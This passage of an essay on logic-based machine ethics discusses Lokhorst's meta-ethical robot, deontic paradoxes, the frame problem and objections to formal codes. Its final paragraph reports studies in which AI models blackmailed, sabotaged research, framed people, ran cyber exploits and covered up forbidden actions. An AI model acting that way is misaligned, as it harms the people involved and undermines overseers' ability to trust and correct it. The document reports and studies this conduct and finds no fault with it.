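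### The missing test for "ought" from "is"

Lokhorst suggested further criteria for later work, including freedom from what he called is-ought fallacies. These are theorems of the form A → OB or A → ¬OB in which A and B contain neither O nor U, so that a purely factual statement implies something about obligation. He reported that, of the seven logics, only R avoids them.

KR lets one derive an obligation from a factual contradiction. Its special principle, (A & ¬A) → B, holds for every B, including statements about obligation, so (A & ¬A) → OB is a theorem of KR. R avoids such theorems but fails on D. If the monitor applied all five criteria, it would reject all seven logics, and the robot would have none to reason in.

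An obligation derived from a contradiction is arguably harmless, because contradictions are never true. This defence of KR is reasonable for a robot whose information is consistent, but less reassuring for one that receives conflicting reports, because KR shares the weakness of classical logic that Bringsjord's group tried to avoid in 2021.

The robot would also have trouble applying the new criterion. One countermodel is enough to show that T1 is not a theorem, whereas the claim that a logic is free of is-ought fallacies covers infinitely many formulas. A prover can refute that claim by finding one offending theorem, but no single countermodel can establish it. Lokhorst knew of a proof that R avoids all such fallacies, and doubted that the computer was "clever enough to see this".

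### What the robot cannot revise

The fixed modules are a more serious limitation than the choice of criteria. Lokhorst began with the worry that a robot's list of do's and don'ts might be faulty, but his robot has no such list to revise. Its only unconditional obligation is OU, and nothing specifies what U is. The robot can only replace one background logic with another, and cannot revise Mally's postulates or the criteria.

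This restriction rules out a simpler solution. Alan Ross Anderson's relevance logic of obligation includes D as an axiom, and T1, T2 and T3 all have countermodels in it. It would therefore pass the four tests without the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. The robot could not find it, because that would require adding a principle to the module that contains Mally's. Anderson's system has problems too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it is a strong competitor that Lokhorst's design had already excluded when the robot chose KR.

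KR is also undecidable, so no program can determine, for every formula, whether it is a theorem. Lokhorst acknowledged that the monitor might therefore remain undecided about R or KR forever, which would be "fatal for a robot on the battlefield or in a hospital". This did not happen with his four formulas, but a working robot would have to keep using KR after the monitor had accepted it. Each new question about a patient would be a new formula, which the robot might not be able to answer in time. Lokhorst described no fallback like the human overseers in Bringsjord's method, though a designer could add one.

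Otherwise, both designs test candidates against a standard set by people. In the intensive-care example, the candidates were four ethical codes and the standard was the best outcome for both patients. Bringsjord and his co-authors kept the logic constant and varied the code, while Lokhorst kept the principles of obligation constant and varied the underlying logic. Lokhorst also assigned the testing to a module of the robot rather than to people. This second difference was small in practice, because Lokhorst did not build a robot. He ran the programs on a computer and called the paper a "proof of concept".

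Engineers could combine the two methods by choosing a logic with Lokhorst's criteria and then using the same programs to compare codes written in it. Each method would cover something the other leaves out, because a good code can have absurd consequences in a bad logic, and conclusions that follow correctly in a good logic can still come from a murderous code.

### Meta-ethics or meta-logic?

Readers who discussed the paper online in 2011 raised that last possibility. One noted that innocent-looking deontic logics can prove that murder is obligatory, and doubted that any of the four criteria would catch this. The doubt was justified, because if someone adds a rule that the robot ought to end a patient's life support, T1, T2 and T3 remain unprovable in KR and D remains provable, so the monitor still accepts the logic.

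Nor does the trouble require a wicked rule. Consider a well-known puzzle about a murderer, Smith, and his victim, Jones:

1. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
2. If Smith murders Jones gently, he murders Jones.
3. By Mally's first postulate, if Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder Jones.

The first line is sensible to say about someone who is going to commit murder anyway, and the second is true by definition. Gentle murder and murder are very closely connected, so relevance logic does not block the conclusion. It follows in all seven logics, including the one the monitor accepts. T1 does not detect the problem because it concerns whether every fact is obligatory, and here only one fact is.

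Another reader replied that a pure logic is not much use until people add axioms about the subject at hand, and that each addition risks a contradiction. On this view, Lokhorst had automated proofs and disproofs of relative consistency, which show whether one set of statements can be added to another without contradiction. The reader thought "simple mechanized meta-logic" a better name for the result than meta-ethics, but noted that it resembles the way philosophers test an ethical theory against particular moral judgments they take as given.

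An easy improvement would be to add concrete theorems to the monitor's list of undesirable ones, such as "the robot ought to end life support without authorisation". This would catch the wicked rule and bring Lokhorst's method close to Bringsjord's. But people would have to write the list, and the robot would find a mistake in it as hard to detect as one in the original code. One reader asked what principles would lead a robot to draw up such a list itself. Lokhorst doesn't answer this in the paper, because he supplied the criteria himself, taking them from Mally and his commentators.

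A broader objection was that the paper puts everything puzzling about morality into the operator O and then manipulates O by deduction without explaining it. The reply was that the paper makes no claims about the nature of morality and only shows how a machine could implement a form of meta-ethics. That describes Lokhorst's aim fairly, but it also means that the robot cannot decide what is obligatory, only how obligations combine once somebody has supplied them. "Meta-logic" is therefore the more accurate term, although testing the logic is part of testing a moral code, as the collapse of Mally's original system showed.

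### Later work

Lokhorst's list of further work included new logics, provers and criteria, as well as languages that can express knowledge, action, intention and time, as DEAL had begun to do. It also included probability, the revision of moral beliefs, and judgments that do not come from inference, such as those based on earlier cases or neural networks. He thought a complete meta-ethical robot was still a long way off.

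Others have since worked on several of these topics. *Relevant Deontic Logic Reconsidered* (Standefer, 2026) criticises existing relevance logics of obligation, proposes alternatives and examines the principle that "ought" implies "can". Lokhorst's monitor could test such systems only if its deontic module could be changed. Lokhorst also suggested judging moral reasoning by how much computation it needs. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) examines the computational demands of ethics for both human minds and machines.

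The LogiKEy framework of Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre comes closest to continuing Lokhorst's experiment. Its users express many deontic logics within higher-order logic, a single, very expressive logic, so the same provers and countermodel finders work on all of them. They can then change the deontic logic, the ethical or legal theory written in it, or the application, and test the combination again. This removes the main restriction in Lokhorst's design, since the principles of obligation can vary along with everything else. But LogiKEy is mainly a tool for human designers, who choose the candidates and decide which results are unacceptable, so it extends Lokhorst's method of testing logics much further than his idea that the robot should do the testing.

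## Three objections to formal codes and how far Lokhorst's proposal meets them

Critics of logic-based machine ethics have raised three objections that apply regardless of a design's details. First, formal codes are brittle and can fail completely in a situation their designers did not plan for. Second, even a robot with a good code must work out which consequences of its actions matter, which is the frame problem. Third, moral judgment may involve more than any code can contain. Lokhorst appears not to have published a point-by-point reply, so his answers must be pieced together from his 2011 paper and a 2013 lecture.

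### Brittleness

Robots that work with people must cope with people who break their obligations. Bringsjord and colleagues conceded that their method gave no guidance for this, and they illustrated the difficulty with a hospital version of Chisholm's paradox. Let s mean "Jones, a surgeon, performs life-saving surgery" and t mean "Jones tells the patient that he is going to operate".

| In symbols | In words |
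|---|---|
| Os | Jones ought to perform the surgery |
| O(s → t) | It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient |
| ¬s → O¬t | If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will |
| ¬s | He does not perform it |

The story is perfectly consistent, and Bringsjord's group were willing to bet that it had happened somewhere. The third line is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises because someone has broken another obligation. Standard deontic logic turns the story into a contradiction:

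1. The axiom O(A → B) → (OA → OB) turns O(s → t) into Os → Ot.
2. Since Os holds, Ot follows.
3. Since ¬s holds, the contrary-to-duty obligation gives O¬t.
4. The axiom OA → ¬O¬A turns Ot into ¬O¬t, which contradicts O¬t.

Writing the second line as s → Ot removes the contradiction, because Jones does not operate and so Ot no longer follows. But under the ordinary "if", the new line is vacuously true because s is false, and "if Jones operates, he ought to rob the patient" is true for the same reason.

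Lokhorst's 2011 paper does not test any logic on this story. The following derivation is not taken from the literature, but it uses only the four lines above, Mally's postulates and KR, the background logic that Lokhorst's robot accepts:

1. By Mally's third postulate, O(s → t) is equivalent to s → Ot, which means that s requires t.
2. One of Mally's theorems is that if P is obligatory and P requires Q, then Q is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the theorems that remain provable in R, so it is also provable in KR, which contains R.
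3. With s as P and t as Q, the theorem gives Ot.
4. ¬s and ¬s → O¬t give O¬t.
5. Formula D, OA → ¬O¬A, is provable in KR, so Ot gives ¬O¬t. This contradicts O¬t.
6. In KR a contradiction implies everything. The robot can now prove that it ought to end a patient's life support, and also that it ought not to.

Rewriting the second line doesn't help here, because the third postulate makes the two versions equivalent. It also doesn't help that KR, unlike classical logic, blocks many "if … then" statements whose halves are unrelated, because whether Jones operates is clearly relevant to what he should tell the patient.

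The logic that the robot accepts therefore fails when one surgeon breaks an obligation, and the four meta-ethical criteria do not detect this. Each criterion tests a single formula without any facts about the world, but the failure comes from combining several obligations with the fact that Jones has broken one of them.

Switching to another background logic would not remove the conflict, because both Ot and O¬t follow in all seven. In R, though, the conflict does not make every statement provable. This can be shown with a model in which each statement is true, false or both, "if" is that of RM3, and OA always has the same value as A. If s, t and U are all "both", then the axioms of R, Mally's postulates and the four lines about Jones are all "true" or "both", while an unrelated false statement remains false. A robot reasoning in R would have two incompatible duties and no way to choose between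 them, but it could not prove that it ought to end life support. KR satisfies D, which R does not, only because in KR a contradiction implies everything, so choosing KR for satisfying D also made the robot more vulnerable to conflicting duties.

A better repair is to change the logic of obligation. Logicians have built deontic logics for contrary-to-duty obligations, and in 2006 Bringsjord's group were trying to adapt and automate some of them. Many of these logics use a two-place operator, O(B | A), for "B is obligatory given A", and rank situations from better to worse. In the best situations, Jones operates and tells the patient. Among the situations where he does not operate, the best are those where he says nothing. O(t | s) and O(¬t | ¬s) are then both true without contradiction.

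LogiKEy can express systems of this kind, and Lokhorst's general method could accommodate them too. A monitor could also include the Jones story among its tests, using a countermodel finder to look for a situation in which all four lines hold. But the robot he described could only have failed such a test, because its principles of obligation are fixed.

### The frame problem

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained the frame problem with a story about three robots. The first fails at its task because it misses a basic implication of what it is doing. The second, an improved model, is too busy drawing conclusions irrelevant to the task. The third is too busy listing the conclusions it has decided to ignore.

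A thought experiment in Gordon Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012) applies the problem to morality. Briggs made the ethics trivial so that any misbehaviour had to have another cause. A robot is in a room with several towers of coloured soda cans. Its one moral rule is that it is wrong to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator, and it knows that the red tower belongs to someone else. When the operator orders it to knock down the red tower, it refuses. The operator then steers it to face the tower and tells it to "go straight". The robot drives into the cans, because nothing it knows connects going straight with knocking down a tower.

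A programmer can easily add that connection. But the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall onto it. Each new ability, such as throwing objects or repainting towers, adds further ways to break the rule. A malicious operator can exploit any that the programmer leaves out, but a robot programmed with all of them may spend its time checking for tricks. Briggs imagined a robotic weapon that, during an enemy attack, works through millions of ways its operators could be misusing it.

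Even a perfect moral reasoner would not solve this problem. The robot in the can room practically has one already, since it correctly applies its single rule to whatever information it receives. It goes wrong because the reasoner never receives the information that going straight will destroy the tower.

People can also give a robot false information. In Briggs's story, the operator tells an improved robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, and the robot believes this. The next version trusts its own sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has given the tower away. A third version stops believing anything the operator says after an unethical order. It resists every trick, but becomes useless to honest people who forget which tower is whose. Briggs concluded that the robot would have to find out whether the operator knows the rule, understands what the order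 will do and still wants it done. It would have to learn much of this from the operator, whose statements are already in doubt.

Lokhorst's monitor does not address any of this, because it examines a logic before any facts arrive. A robot reasoning in KR would therefore hit the red tower too. In relevance logic, "relevance" means a connection between the two halves of an "if … then" statement, not importance to the task at hand. R and KR still have infinitely many theorems, and neither provides a way to pick out the ones that matter to a robot about to move. Lokhorst did list "the moral frame problem" among the topics for further work on the fringe of logic or beyond it, next to non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, but he did not propose a solution.

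One practical measure is to let a person overrule the robot's moral checks and to record who did so, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested for military robots. Briggs thought this would also deal with the overload. It would not protect the red tower from its enemy, though, because the person who can overrule the robot might be the malicious operator. Briggs saw nothing that made the frame problem insoluble in principle, but thought a solution might be a long way off.

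### Moral judgment

A robot with a sound logic and all the relevant facts may still lack a code worth following, because some philosophers deny that anyone can write morality down as a set of rules. Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, hold that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. Pleasure, for example, usually counts in favour of an action, but not when someone is enjoying another's pain. On this view, MedEthEx's scale for autonomy, on which more is always better, was a mistake from the start. A particularist would also expect GenEth to keep requesting further morally relevant features without end. The dispute goes back to the field's first meetings, since the AAAI symposium of 2005 included a paper called *Particularism and Generalism*.

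Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used the point against autonomous weapons. They argued that acting well takes moral judgment, that no code can capture this judgment, and that a machine that can only follow a code will therefore make moral mistakes. People who are not particularists can also accept the first two claims. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that all rules of conduct need exceptions, and Ross left the weighing of duties to judgment.

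Their other argument was that even a machine that never made a mistake would not act for the right reasons. They compared it to a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral considerations. They regarded this as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but accepted that other reasons could outweigh it, for instance if the weapons behaved much better than human soldiers. The argument is a weak objection to the robots in Bringsjord's intensive-care unit, because a patient on life support has far more interest in whether the robot keeps it running than in the robot's reasons for doing so.

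Bringsjord's rule against building life-or-death robots without a clearly statable code answers part of the case against codes, because it only requires a code for each robot's job. Nobody has to codify all of morality to forbid a hospital robot to end life support without authorisation, and the robot calls a person when its code gives no verdict. This works well for narrow tasks, but a code can also give a definite verdict that is wrong, as the Jones story shows, and then the robot has no reason to call anyone. The two sides may not disagree much in practice about weapons that choose their own targets, because Bringsjord's own rule forbids building such a weapon if no one can state the principles for it.

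*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) makes a related criticism, about obedience, of Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", a program that would keep a military robot's use of force within set rules. It argues that correcting deviations from a reference action is a poor model of morality, because it omits conscience and dissent, and that the proposal confuses laws and terms of engagement with moral rules. Lokhorst's robot goes slightly further than a governor, since it can reject a logic it has been using. But it cannot object to Mally's postulates, the criteria or an order, so it has nothing resembling a conscience.

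### Lokhorst's doubts in 2013

Lokhorst came to share some of these doubts. In February 2013 he lectured in Utrecht for KIVI, the Dutch engineering society. KIVI's announcement was fairly hopeful, mentioning developments in modern logic that were clear enough for computer programs to implement and could help settle who is responsible when an autonomous robot misbehaves. Lokhorst's conclusions in his slides, *Robotethiek en Robo-ethiek* (2013), were much gloomier.

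The title contrasts robot ethics, in which robots reason about right and wrong, with roboethics, in which people reason about robots. Lokhorst discussed explicit ethical agents, the starting point of his 2011 paper. He said that nobody knew how to build them, because every existing ethical theory fell short.

| Theory | Lokhorst's complaint |
|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Every consequence has further consequences, so the calculation never stops |
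| Utilitarianism | What is happiness, how does one measure it, and how does one explain it to a robot? |
| Kant's ethics | It takes a gigantic thought experiment about everyone following the same rule, and it is unclear what counts as the same rule |
| Prima facie duties | What if several duties conflict? |
| Aristotle's virtue ethics | What if several virtues conflict? |
| Divine command theory | Commands can conflict too, and different gods give different commands |

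Some of these complaints are too hasty. MedEthEx did have a method for handling conflicting duties, although only for one dilemma. The complaint about consequentialism is essentially the frame problem, which affects any robot that has to predict the results of its actions. Still, the table poses a problem for Lokhorst's earlier proposal, because almost all the complaints are about the content of morality, and his 2011 robot could change only its background logic.

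The law was no easier to program. The Geneva Conventions protect people who take no part in the fighting, but recognising these people takes common sense, and Lokhorst asked how a robot was supposed to use it. He called explicit ethical agents a "fata morgana", a mirage, and concluded that there should be no autonomous robots and that trained military personnel who know the Geneva Conventions should stay "in the loop".

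He was more hopeful about implicit ethical agents, which behave acceptably because of how people have designed them. Designers could aim to give robots virtues such as courage, compassion and perseverance. They would first have to be clear about their requirements, and the Geneva Conventions would have to become as precise as the rules of chess. Morality would still be difficult to codify, but the task would fall to the designers instead of the robot, and people are better placed to deal with it because they can discuss a hard case before they build anything.

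Lokhorst also thought that implicit agents raised no problem about who is responsible for harm. Responsibility was a main theme of the lecture, which drew on a chapter from the previous year, Lokhorst and van den Hoven (2012), *Responsibility for military robots*. He began with the Prytaneion, a court in ancient Athens that tried objects which had killed someone, and asked whether drones called for its return. He thought responsibility was clear for remote-controlled robots and for fully autonomous ones, but not for those in between. He compared the cases in between to the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed 193 people, and the train crash at Eschede, which killed 101. So many people contribute to such disasters that it is hard to say who is to blame. This is a problem for his own recommendation, because a robot that does part of the work itself while a person supervises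 it is one of the cases in between.

Since then, programs have become much better at working with vague instructions. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues assumed that nobody could give a robot Asimov's laws in English and expect it to obey. Anthropic now uses roughly such a code, the plain-language *Claude's Constitution*, to train its language model Claude, though it warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) concedes, much as a particularist would, that no document can anticipate every value that may come up, and says that the aim is good judgment in context. The evidence on how far such training carries over to new situations is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested an older Claude model on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame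 someone for a crime. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well with far less data, and gave better results on a broader audit. Direct training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered misconduct there but not on separate audits. In December 2026 Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved in notable ways, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Models trained in this way can apply a code that nobody has translated into formulas, but the training does not prove that they will behave well, which is what Bringsjord's group wanted logic to do.
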